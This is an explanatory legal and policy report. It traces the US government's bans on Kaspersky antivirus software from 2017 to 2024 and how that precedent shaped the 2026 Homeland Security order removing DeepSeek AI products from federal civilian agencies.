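# The Kaspersky software bans as a template for restricting Chinese AI models

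## What was the 2017 federal ban on Kaspersky, and why did it survive in court?

In September 2017 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, from their computers. Congress wrote a wider version of the ban into law three months later, and in 2024 the Department of Commerce barred Kaspersky from selling such software to anyone in the United States. These bans come up in the debate over DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers because of a similar worry that a foreign government might use its power over a supplier to reach the supplier's American users. Homeland Security also acted against DeepSeek in 2026 under a statute that Congress had passed partly because of Kaspersky.

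### The software and the suspicions

An antivirus program searches a computer for malicious code and blocks or deletes what it finds. To do this, it must be able to open almost any file, so it runs with the highest level of privileges. It also needs a constant connection to its maker, which keeps sending updates as new malware appears. Many products send suspicious files back to the maker for analysis.

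Whoever controls the maker can abuse both channels. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarized an assessment by Homeland Security's analysts of how this could happen. An attacker could copy a file on the pretext of inspecting it for malware, install malicious code disguised as a security update, withhold needed updates, or make the program overlook chosen malware. None of this requires a hidden back door, because copying, deleting and updating files are the program's ordinary functions.

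Eugene Kaspersky founded the company in 1997 and still ran it from Moscow in 2017. It claimed more than 400 million users worldwide. The licences that U.S. federal agencies held in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of the annual U.S. sales of Kaspersky's American subsidiary.

The case against Kaspersky rested largely on Russian law. Jeanette Manfra, the Homeland Security official who prepared it, wrote that the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency, could compel Russian companies to assist it and to install equipment or software it needed. The FSB could also intercept all traffic on Russian networks, presumably including traffic between Kaspersky and its American customers. Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, later supported this reading in a report for the department. The argument applied even if Kaspersky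 acted in good faith, because the FSB could exploit the company's access with or without its consent.

Manfra also pointed to personal ties. Eugene Kaspersky graduated from an institute sponsored by the KGB, the FSB's Soviet predecessor, and worked for the Russian Ministry of Defence. The company held FSB licences and certificates, and press reports said its founder remained close to Russian intelligence officers. This evidence was weaker. Kaspersky denied any improper relationship with the Russian government and objected that the department was relying on anonymous, uncorroborated sources. Even so, when Senator Marco Rubio asked six intelligence agency heads in May 2017 whether they would use Kaspersky software on their own computers, all said no.

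In October 2017, a few weeks after the Homeland Security order, the Wall Street Journal reported the most damaging allegation, that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to steal classified files from the home computer of a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. News reports later connected the story with Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee rather than a contractor. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that Pho had worked since 2006 in the unit that develops the agency's hacking tools, and that he pleaded guilty to taking classified material home between 2010 and 2015. He was sentenced to 66 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. The conviction was for keeping the files, so it did not settle how anyone else obtained them.

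Kaspersky agreed that its software had collected NSA material but gave an innocent explanation. In its *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident*, the company traced the episode to September 11, 2014, when a home version of its product detected new variants of malware from the Equation group, a hacking team widely believed to be part of the NSA. The user had left automatic submission of suspicious samples on, so the program uploaded an archive that turned out to contain source code. Kaspersky said that it deleted the source code and the apparently classified documents, kept only the compiled malware, and would give its data to an independent auditor. It also suggested that the material might have been stolen another way, because the computer had been infected with Mokes, a backdoor sold on Russian criminal forums, as Dark Reading reported in *Ex-NSA Developer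 Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence*.

Both accounts fit the known facts, and even Kaspersky's version confirms that an antivirus product working as designed can send secret files to its maker. But the government has never shown publicly that Kaspersky knowingly helped Russian intelligence, or that anyone used its products to break into a federal system. Kaspersky Lab stated in a later court complaint that Homeland Security officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence of such a breach. The classified record, which acting Homeland Security secretary Elaine Duke said supported her decision, may contain more evidence.

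### Binding Operational Directive 17-01

Duke issued the order on September 13, 2017, as a binding operational directive, a compulsory cybersecurity instruction to federal civilian agencies. The law allows such directives when a threat or vulnerability is only "reasonably suspected." Duke relied on this low threshold, writing that the risk existed whether or not Kaspersky or the Russian government had already exploited the products.

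The text, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes as CISA's *BOD 17-01*, gave agencies three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, by October 13, each agency had to search its systems for Kaspersky products and report what it found, on how many machines, and how it had looked.
- Within 60 days, by November 12, it had to submit a removal plan covering costs, possible replacements and any security functions that would be affected.
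- At 90 days, on December 12, it had to start carrying out the plan, and then report every 30 days until the products were gone.

The directive had sizeable gaps. It did not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It also did not cover Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, which is harder to find than Kaspersky-branded software. Agencies could keep buying the company's threat intelligence and security training.

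Kaspersky got its hearing after the directive was issued but before the removal deadline. Eugene Kaspersky had written to the department in July offering information, and the department had replied in August that it would be in touch, but the company heard nothing more until it received the directive. It filed a long rebuttal on November 10 and met officials on November 29 for discussions that included ways to reduce the risk. On December 6 Duke confirmed the directive without changes. By then fourteen agencies had reported finding Kaspersky products, and some had already removed them.

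Duke also explained why she had not used debarment, the usual way to exclude a contractor. Debarment stops future contracts for a limited period. It would have left installed software in place and let other vendors keep selling Kaspersky products to the government.

### Section 1634

Congress had been working on its own ban since the summer. A Senate committee first proposed to keep Kaspersky software out of the Department of Defense, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen then offered an amendment covering the whole government. The ban became section 1634 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018, the annual defense policy law, which President Trump signed on December 12, 2017. From October 1, 2018, no part of the federal government could use any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part".

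Those words extended the ban to embedded code. Section 1634 also dropped the directive's exceptions for military and intelligence systems, and it covered Kaspersky's successors and affiliates. It had no expiry date and set no conditions under which the company could regain eligibility. A separate clause required the Secretary of Defense to review how the government removes suspect products in general.

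### The lawsuits

Kaspersky sued in December 2017 to challenge the directive, arguing that Homeland Security had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, and the constitutional right to due process. The government answered that winning this case would not help the company while section 1634 remained in force. Kaspersky therefore filed a second suit in February 2018, challenging that section as a bill of attainder.

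A bill of attainder is a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The English Parliament used such laws to sentence people to death, and the U.S. Constitution forbids them. American courts also apply the prohibition to lesser penalties, such as banishment, confiscation or exclusion from a profession. A challenger has to show that the law singles out its target and punishes it. Section 1634 named Kaspersky, so the only dispute was whether it punished the company. Kaspersky argued that Congress had branded it disloyal and taken away its federal business without any court finding that it had done wrong.

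The district court dismissed both suits on May 30, 2018, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed on November 30. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) gave most weight to the functional test, which asks whether a law's burdens can reasonably be said to serve some purpose other than punishment. A mismatch between burden and purpose condemns a law only if it is so large that the stated purpose looks like a pretence.

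Judge Tatel thought the ban was plainly meant to protect federal networks. Russia had shown that it would attack them, and experts had warned Congress that it could do so through Kaspersky with or without the company's help. Removing the software was "a rather conventional response" to such a risk, and Congress did not have to wait for harm to occur. The burden was also limited. Tatel stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the products, which left everyone else free to buy them.

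Kaspersky argued that Congress could have chosen a milder measure by setting an expiry date, exempting services, allowing the software if the company left Russia, or leaving the matter to debarment. Tatel replied that each of these would have either protected federal systems less well or spared the company very little. He agreed with Duke that debarment would leave existing software running. Kaspersky also asked why Congress had not written a general rule for every security company with operations in Russia. The court answered that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first, and that on the evidence before it, Kaspersky's combination of deep access and Russian ties was unique.

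Kaspersky also lost on the remaining tests, which concerned history and motive. The laws that the Supreme Court had struck down as bills of attainder barred people, including former Confederate sympathizers and Communists, from their occupations over suspected disloyalty. Kaspersky was a corporation with customers worldwide, and Tatel compared section 1634 to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". As evidence of a wish to punish, the company could cite only a few public remarks by Shaheen, which the judges read as concern for security.

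The suit against the directive failed on standing, which requires that a court be able to remedy the plaintiff's injury. Section 1634 banned everything the directive did and more, so striking down the directive would not have helped Kaspersky.

The government's victory was narrower than it can look. No court decided whether Homeland Security had treated Kaspersky fairly or had enough evidence, because Kaspersky's case against the department ended before the judges reached those questions. No court found that the allegations were true, either. Tatel used the congressional hearings only to establish what Congress had been told. His opinion also relied on private customers' freedom to keep buying Kaspersky's software, so it offers much less support for a law that would take that freedom away.

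### A standing procedure: FASCSA

The directive and section 1634 were both improvised for one company. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) created a permanent procedure, and Kaspersky was a leading reason for it, though not the only one. Senators James Lankford and Claire McCaskill introduced the bill in June 2018. The announcement from Lankford's office, *Senators Lankford and McCaskill Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Safeguard National Security* (2018), presented the bill as a response to problems with Kaspersky and with ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. According to the announcement, intelligence agencies had known of the Kaspersky risk for years but had not shared the information widely with the rest of the government.

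In its report *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018* (2018), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs listed Kaspersky first among its examples of why the law was needed, ahead of the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. The committee wrote that the case had "made clear the potential threat" to civilian agencies, and noted that the Department of Homeland Security had never before used a directive to remove a product. But it also cited official warnings about foreign suppliers going back to 2011, so the concern predated the Kaspersky case. Congress passed the act in December 2018.

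FASCSA set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body chaired by an official from the White House budget office. Its members include Homeland Security, the Department of Defense, the Justice and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The council can open a review when a member refers a supplier, the head of an agency asks in writing, or anyone else sends it credible information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Regulations* (2021) list the factors it should consider. Many of these factors resemble Duke's concerns about Kaspersky: the product's system privileges, the laws of the supplier's home country, its executives' ties to a foreign government, and any transfer of data abroad.

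If the council finds a serious risk, it can recommend an exclusion order, which bars agencies from buying the product, or a removal order, which requires them to take it off their systems. It must explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why they were inadequate. The supplier receives a confidential notice and has 30 days to respond. The council may withdraw its recommendation if the supplier reduces the risk enough. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities* section on the council, foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order.

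The council can only recommend orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security issues them for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. These officials must review each order at least once a year, and an agency can ask for an exception. Orders can also bind government contractors, but not private buyers outside federal work. A supplier has 60 days to challenge an order and must do so in the D.C. Circuit, where the government may show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees. Unlike Kaspersky in its suit over the directive, the supplier can ask the judges to decide whether the order was arbitrary or lacked substantial support in the record.

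The procedure then produced no published order for almost seven years. The first came on September 15, 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence's office excluded the software company Acronis AG, as Inside Government Contracts reported in *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Homeland Security issued its order against DeepSeek in 2026.

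## How did the 2024 Commerce ban work, and what did it achieve?

The 2017 federal ban left private buyers free to keep using Kaspersky. In 2024, the Department of Commerce barred the company from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States or updating copies already installed. Commerce relied on an order President Trump had signed in 2019, so it did not need a new law. Kaspersky was the first company banned under that order.

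### Executive Order 13873

The order declares a national emergency over foreign technology under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners. It applies to information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which it defines as hardware, software and services meant mainly to process, store, retrieve or communicate data electronically (Federal Register, 2019).

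Commerce can prohibit a transaction in such technology if two conditions hold. A foreign adversary must own, control or have jurisdiction over the supplier. The transaction must also create at least one of these risks:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- any other unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

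The last item could cover almost any concern the department has. In January 2021, Commerce published regulations that list China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as the foreign adversaries.

The order covers purchases, imports, installation and use by any person under U.S. jurisdiction, so it applies to private buyers, such as a household buying an antivirus subscription, as well as to federal agencies. An existing contract does not exempt a transaction. Commerce may also act against a whole class of transactions, or allow a risky transaction if the supplier adopts mitigation measures.

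### From referral to ban

The Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's American sales on August 25, 2021. Commerce first had to show that the sales were "covered transactions" under its regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains how they qualified. Kaspersky sold to Americans through a Massachusetts subsidiary, so the sales fell under U.S. jurisdiction. A Russian company held the rights to the software, so a foreign party had an interest in the property. The sales had continued after January 19, 2021, when the regulations began to apply. The products also belonged to listed types of technology, partly because they handled sensitive personal data and had customers in critical infrastructure. Most popular software from Russia or China would probably meet these criteria, so the outcome depended on the assessment of risk.

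Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky on May 25, 2022. The company apparently had no earlier notice of the review, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*. Officials met Kaspersky twice that year. On October 5, 2023, they served it with an Initial Determination, which proposed a ban and explained why. Kaspersky gave a briefing in December, responded in writing on January 3, 2024, and added details about its proposed mitigation measures on January 12.

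Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the Final Determination on June 14, and the department announced it on June 20. Commerce first needed the agreement of nine other agencies, and Morrison Foerster reported that all nine approved. The process took almost three years, longer than the one in 2017, but it gave Kaspersky a chance to respond to a detailed draft before the decision. Homeland Security had not given the company that chance before issuing its directive.

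### The three findings

Commerce first found that Russia could give Kaspersky orders. The company did much of its design and development in Russia, and its founder and majority owner lived there. Like Homeland Security in 2017, Commerce relied on the Russian laws that oblige companies to help the FSB, and it cited the same report by Peter Maggs. Kaspersky did not dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with FSB requests.

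Commerce's second finding was that Kaspersky had access to users' data. Its software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from which a program can reach everything on a device. Kaspersky's engineers could alter the software to send data to servers in Russia. Commerce also worried about the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), a cloud service that received suspicious files from participating users, along with details such as the users' location, account names and running applications. Kaspersky chose which indicators marked a file as suspicious and could change them daily, so it could in principle choose indicators that picked out valuable documents instead of malware. Other companies also built Kaspersky's code into their own products, sometimes under their own brand, and their customers might not know they were running it.

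Commerce also found, as Homeland Security's analysts had, that Kaspersky could install malicious software or hold back updates. It added that scanning computers around the world gave the company early knowledge of flaws in other firms' software and of which devices ran that software. Russian hackers with this information could break into those devices without Kaspersky planting anything.

These findings describe what Kaspersky could do and what Russia could compel it to do. The Final Determination does not identify a case in which Russia used the software to spy on an American. When reporters asked for evidence, Raimondo and other officials declined to give specifics, according to the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day. One Commerce official insisted that the threat was more than theoretical. The official believed that Russia either was already using Kaspersky or would be willing to, the cybersecurity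 news site The Record reported.

In June 2024, Commerce publicly accused Kaspersky of cooperating with Russian intelligence, in a separate decision to restrict exports to three Kaspersky companies. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (2026), by the technology policy researcher Sherman, quotes a more specific allegation from a September 2023 advisory by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The advisory stated that former Russian intelligence officers working at Kaspersky, some of them executives, still gave the intelligence services data that identified clients. If true, this would be far more serious than exposure to Russian law. But the advisory gave the public little means of checking the claim, and the published part of the Final Determination does not mention it.

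Commerce wrote that Kaspersky might well improve its customers' security, but that this did not necessarily make the country safer, because Russia could still use the product for strategic harm. The argument is reasonable, but the published text contains no estimate of how many customers might end up with worse protection, so it does not really compare the two risks.

### Why Commerce rejected Kaspersky's proposals

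Kaspersky argued that the department did not have enough evidence for a ban. Publicly, it blamed "the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns", according to Semafor's *US bans sales of Kaspersky antivirus software over Russian security risk concerns*. The complaint that the concerns were theoretical has some merit, since Commerce disclosed little about actual misuse. But it did not help the company legally, because Executive Order 13873 requires an undue or unacceptable risk, not proof that harm has already happened.

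The company also argued that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated statistics or data that nobody could trace to an individual. Commerce rejected this argument because Kaspersky's leaders could change its internal data policies at any time, and its engineers could get around them by building weaknesses into the code. The company's own licence agreement let it collect device identifiers, registration data and locations, which together could identify a person. A feature for finding lost devices could also operate the camera.

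Kaspersky then offered two groups of mitigation measures:

- It proposed changes to its American operations and staffing. Commerce answered that employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the technical systems, so the FSB could still make use of them.
- It proposed technical and operational safeguards. Commerce answered that these would not deal with weaknesses introduced while programmers outside the United States wrote the code. Nor would they stop Kaspersky from withholding updates or misusing its access to the kernel.

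The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that none of the technical measures for protecting data would be "completely effective", alone or together. Few security measures meet such a demanding standard. The details are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether Commerce dismissed a workable plan. Its published reasons suggest that only separating Kaspersky's American business from its foreign operations would have come close to satisfying the department, and Kaspersky would then no longer have been selling the same product.

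### What the ban covered

The ban applied to Kaspersky's antivirus software, its other cybersecurity products and services, and third-party products containing its software. It took effect in two steps:

- From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with U.S. persons for any of these.
- From September 29, 2024, it could not provide updates or operate KSN in the United States or on any U.S. person's system. Resale, licensing for resale, and integration into other products also became illegal on that date.

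The restrictions applied to American citizens and companies even when they were abroad, and they also bound Kaspersky's successors. Threat intelligence, security training and consulting remained legal if they were purely informational or educational. Homeland Security had made a similar exception in 2017.

People and businesses outside government could keep using Kaspersky software they already had, although Sherman describes the measure as effectively banning Americans from using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) states that they would face no legal penalties for doing so, but urges them to switch quickly. Penalties applied to Kaspersky and to those who helped it break the rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks* (2024) puts the penalty for each violation at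 $307,922 or twice the value of the transaction.

Commerce therefore relied on the lack of updates to drive customers away. Without updates, an antivirus program gradually loses its ability to detect new malware, so most customers would have a strong reason to leave. Those who stayed would become easier to attack because the American government had blocked their updates, even though it had listed withheld updates among the dangers of Kaspersky. The department gave users about three months to find a replacement.

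The government announced two other measures against Kaspersky that week, and people often confuse them with the ban. In one, Commerce added two Russian Kaspersky companies and one British one to the Entity List for allegedly cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. It did this under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters would need a licence to send these companies controlled American goods or technology, and Commerce would normally refuse it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Russian Cybersecurity Firm to Entity List, Issues ICTS Restrictions* (2024). The listing alone would not have stopped Americans from buying the antivirus program.

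On June 21 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on twelve senior people at AO Kaspersky Lab, the Russian company that held the software rights. Such sanctions freeze a person's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with that person. They did not cover Kaspersky itself or its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, as the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions with Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination* (2024) pointed out.

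### What happened to the users

Kaspersky denied that it was a threat, but in July 2024 it announced that it would wind down its U.S. operations and lay off its staff there. It then arranged to transfer its American consumer customers to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango Group.

In September an update on Windows computers removed Kaspersky's program and installed UltraAV in its place, which angered many customers. Kaspersky had emailed them that UltraAV would take over their protection, but many had missed the message or had not understood that the switch would be automatic. Some thought malware had infected their computers. Others objected to receiving software from a company they had never heard of. Kaspersky said it made the switch so that customers would not be left without protection when its updates stopped.

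This looks like an honest attempt to manage a forced exit, and nothing suggests that Russian intelligence was involved. It also spared customers a gap in their protection. But it was the clearest public demonstration of the power that worried Commerce. Kaspersky had used its ordinary update channel to replace one highly privileged program with another on many American computers, often without the owners' knowledge.

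It is harder to establish how many Americans kept using Kaspersky. The number of its U.S. customers was confidential when the ban began, according to The Record, so there is no firm public baseline for measuring the decline. The ban clearly ended Kaspersky's legal antivirus business in the United States. It is unknown whether the ban also prevented any spying, since the government never said publicly how much had been going on.

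### Connected vehicles and the office's decline

Commerce expected to use the power often, calling the Kaspersky case "the first of many" in its published guidance, as Morrison Foerster noted. But the department has not announced a ban on another company. Its only other major use of the power has been a rule on connected vehicles (cars that communicate with outside networks), completed in January 2025.

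Commerce investigated Kaspersky and weighed its answers before banning its software, but the vehicle rule restricts a whole class of products because their makers or suppliers have ties to China or Russia. Beginning with model year 2027, the rule bars software from such suppliers in passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds if it connects the car to outside networks or drives it automatically. It also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling any connected vehicles in the United States, starting the same model year. Restrictions on connectivity hardware begin with model year 2030.

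A rule based on origin can cover an entire industry without years of work on each company, but it also covers products that nobody meant to restrict. By June 2026 Ford was asking Commerce for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Commerce handles such cases through exemptions. The law firm Akin's *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule* (2026) reports that Commerce also created a registry of approved suppliers that month, and carmakers can use the products listed there without applying individually.

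Congress may write a version of the vehicle rule into law. On December 3, 2026, lawmakers from both parties and both chambers announced an agreement on a bill to ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) presents the bill as protecting both American manufacturing and national security. Kaspersky's software raised no comparable question about American jobs.

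Outside the car industry, the Commerce office that runs the ICTS program has nearly stopped issuing restrictions. It dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones, and in January 2026 the administration pushed out the office's executive director, Elizabeth Cannon, according to *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026). In February, a Reuters story published in The Standard as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported that the government had also shelved measures against Chinese data center equipment, Chinese electric trucks and buses, and routers made by TP-Link, a California company that split from a Chinese one. Two sources told Reuters that after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in October 2025, managers told the office's staff to "focus on Iran and Russia". Commerce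 replied that it was still using its powers against risks from foreign technology.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment and telecommunications, has meanwhile become much more active. It keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that it considers a threat to national security, and it added Kaspersky's security products in March 2022. New devices on the list cannot get the approval that almost anything emitting radio waves needs before sale. The FCC added foreign-made drones in December 2025, routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026. Commerce had been considering rules for several of the same products. Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) concludes from this that the FCC has taken the lead, but that the new listings may not all survive in court.

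The Commerce office has effectively been sidelined, but probably not mainly by the FCC. The Reuters reporting suggests that the administration held the office back to protect its truce with China. The FCC's recent listings often cover products from every foreign country, which may make them easier to reconcile with the truce than a rule aimed at Chinese companies.

The FCC also cannot fully take over the office's work, because its strongest power depends on radio emissions and downloaded software has none. To remove another software maker from the private market as it removed Kaspersky, the government would most likely have to use the Commerce power again or ask Congress for a new law.

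## How has the Kaspersky precedent been used against DeepSeek and other Chinese AI?

The federal government has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, roughly as it did with Kaspersky's in 2017. It has not announced anything like the Commerce Department's 2024 Kaspersky ban for any Chinese AI developer, so American companies and individuals can still use Chinese models. The Kaspersky case shaped the law behind the DeepSeek order, but Congress's own proposals draw more on the TikTok and Huawei cases.

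### The first restrictions

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasoned step by step and came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Within days DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. People could use R1 as a hosted service, which sent whatever they typed to DeepSeek's servers, or download the open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

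Governments restricted the DeepSeek app first. In late January, the U.S. Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and NASA blocked it soon after. Texas banned it from state government devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia followed in February. South Korea restricted it on government computers the same month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

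*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that there was no general federal rule yet and that each agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek, as the Department of Commerce did.

### The bills in Congress

Members of the House introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, and a Senate version, S.765, followed later that month. The main provision, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would give the White House budget office 60 days from the bill's passage to write standards requiring agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company it owns.

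The DeepSeek bill's wording follows the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of 2022, which gave the budget office the same 60 days and defined TikTok in nearly the same terms. Section 1634, the 2017 statute against Kaspersky, was much broader and also covered Kaspersky code inside other firms' products. The DeepSeek bill targets an app on an official's phone or computer, and it is at best unclear whether the bill would cover a DeepSeek model that an American software company had built into its own product.

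The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would go further by having the Federal Acquisition Security Council keep a public list of AI systems from China and other foreign adversaries. Agencies could not buy or use a listed system without an exemption, such as one for research. The Kaspersky affair helped create the council, but the bill would replace the council's supplier-by-supplier investigations with a general rule based on origin.

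Neither bill appears to have become law. Homeland Security relied on the 2018 statute when it acted against DeepSeek in 2026, and two House committee chairmen were still recommending a wider federal ban on Chinese models that November. Congress did pass a narrower measure in December 2025, aimed at DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

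### Who has cited Kaspersky

*Cybersecurity Risk From Kaspersky to TikTok* (Sutherland and Dempsey, May 2025) describes the 2017 federal ban on Kaspersky software as the government's first concrete action against geopolitical risk in information technology. Daniel Sutherland knows this history partly firsthand, as the first chief counsel of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The article traces the policy from Kaspersky through the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks to the law requiring TikTok's sale. Sutherland and Dempsey find that both parties supported these measures, that the courts refused to overturn them, and that the government was moving from improvised bans to standing procedures. They predict that restrictions on Chinese companies will keep expanding.

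Sutherland and Dempsey's article never mentions DeepSeek or Chinese AI. They wrote about a new Justice Department rule on foreign access to Americans' sensitive data, and discussed the TP-Link router as a possible next target. Two weeks earlier, members of Congress had urged Commerce to prohibit future sales of TP-Link equipment under Executive Order 13873, the order behind the Kaspersky ban. Anyone who uses the article against DeepSeek must also argue that an AI model is dangerous in the same way as antivirus software or a router.

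Courts have relied on the Kaspersky ruling more directly. When Huawei challenged its exclusion from federal purchasing as a bill of attainder, the judge rejected the claim, relying largely on the Kaspersky decision, Sutherland and Dempsey write. TikTok made the same argument against the law ordering its sale. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who had sat on the Kaspersky panel, rejected it for a unanimous court. The TikTok case matters more for private users of Chinese AI because that law applied to an app on ordinary people's phones, whereas Kaspersky and Huawei had lost only government-related business. However, the law would have let the app continue under a new owner.

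Politicians and officials also mention Kaspersky in passing, in lists of products that governments have already banned. Texas's list of technologies prohibited on state devices, for instance, includes Kaspersky, DeepSeek and TikTok. Such a list shows that governments have grown used to excluding foreign technology, but it is not evidence that the products pose the same risk.

### The 2026 DeepSeek order

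Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 under FASCSA, the 2018 supply chain law, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The order is dated July 24, 2026, although Johnson dates Mullin's letter to June 26. The Federal Register published the order on October 20.

The order gives civilian agencies two duties, as Bot Mutiny describes them:

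- They must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. This covers agencies' lists of approved products and online marketplaces as well as ordinary contracts.
- They must remove DeepSeek's products from their systems immediately or ask for an exception. The duty extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations."

The order's main reasons concern data. According to the order, DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide powers to enter private companies' infrastructure. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they create an account, and the company may also track them by "digital fingerprints" of their devices. An official who types sensitive material into the app may be sending it to China, where it "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs." The order also cites research that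 found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

All of these reasons apply to the hosted service. Of the reasons Bot Mutiny reports, only the warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" also applies to a model running on an American computer with no connection to DeepSeek. The quoted passages give no example of a model that contains either. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns would also apply to American AI services. DeepSeek differs from those services mainly because it is under Chinese jurisdiction, and Russian jurisdiction set Kaspersky apart in the same way.

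The order does not define "DeepSeek implementations". The phrase plainly covers a chatbot that passes its users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, and probably a product that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on an American server. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a new model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers, or an ordinary program that a developer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Under a broad reading, agencies would have to investigate how their suppliers built each product. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking these third-party products as a major problem.

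Agencies can request exceptions in writing within 60 days of the order, for example because removal would disrupt a critical mission or harm the national interest. CISA decides whether to grant them. Until agencies finish the removal, the order encourages them to monitor their network traffic and watch for data leaving their systems.

If the 60 days are counted from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. The notice includes no instructions for counting them. Agencies presumably received the order directly in the summer, so the delay may have had little effect on them, but it kept the public and many suppliers from learning what the government had decided. The first FASCSA order, against Acronis, also appeared late, about two months after it took effect in July 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

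### How the order compares with the Kaspersky directive

Homeland Security acted for similar reasons in 2017 and 2026, but the two measures worked differently.

| | Directive 17-01 against Kaspersky | 2026 DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Homeland Security's power to issue cybersecurity directives | FASCSA, after a council recommendation |
| Agencies covered | Civilian agencies, except national security systems | Civilian agencies, except national security systems |
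| Timetable | Search within 30 days, plan within 60, start removal at 90 | Stop buying and remove immediately, or request an exception |
| Other companies' products | Excluded Kaspersky code embedded in them | Includes those "developed using DeepSeek implementations" |
| Exceptions | Threat intelligence and training | Case by case, with CISA's approval |
| Supplier's chance to respond | After the directive, before removal began | Under FASCSA, 30 days after notice of the recommendation |
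| Publication | Same day | About three months later |

Mullin's DeepSeek order tries to cover code inside other companies' products from the start. This was the weakest point of Directive 17-01, and Congress had to close the gap for Kaspersky with section 1634. But the DeepSeek order calls for immediate removal, without the directive's earlier stages of searching and planning. An agency can quickly block an app or a website, but removing a model from a contractor's software is much harder because the agency may not know it is there.

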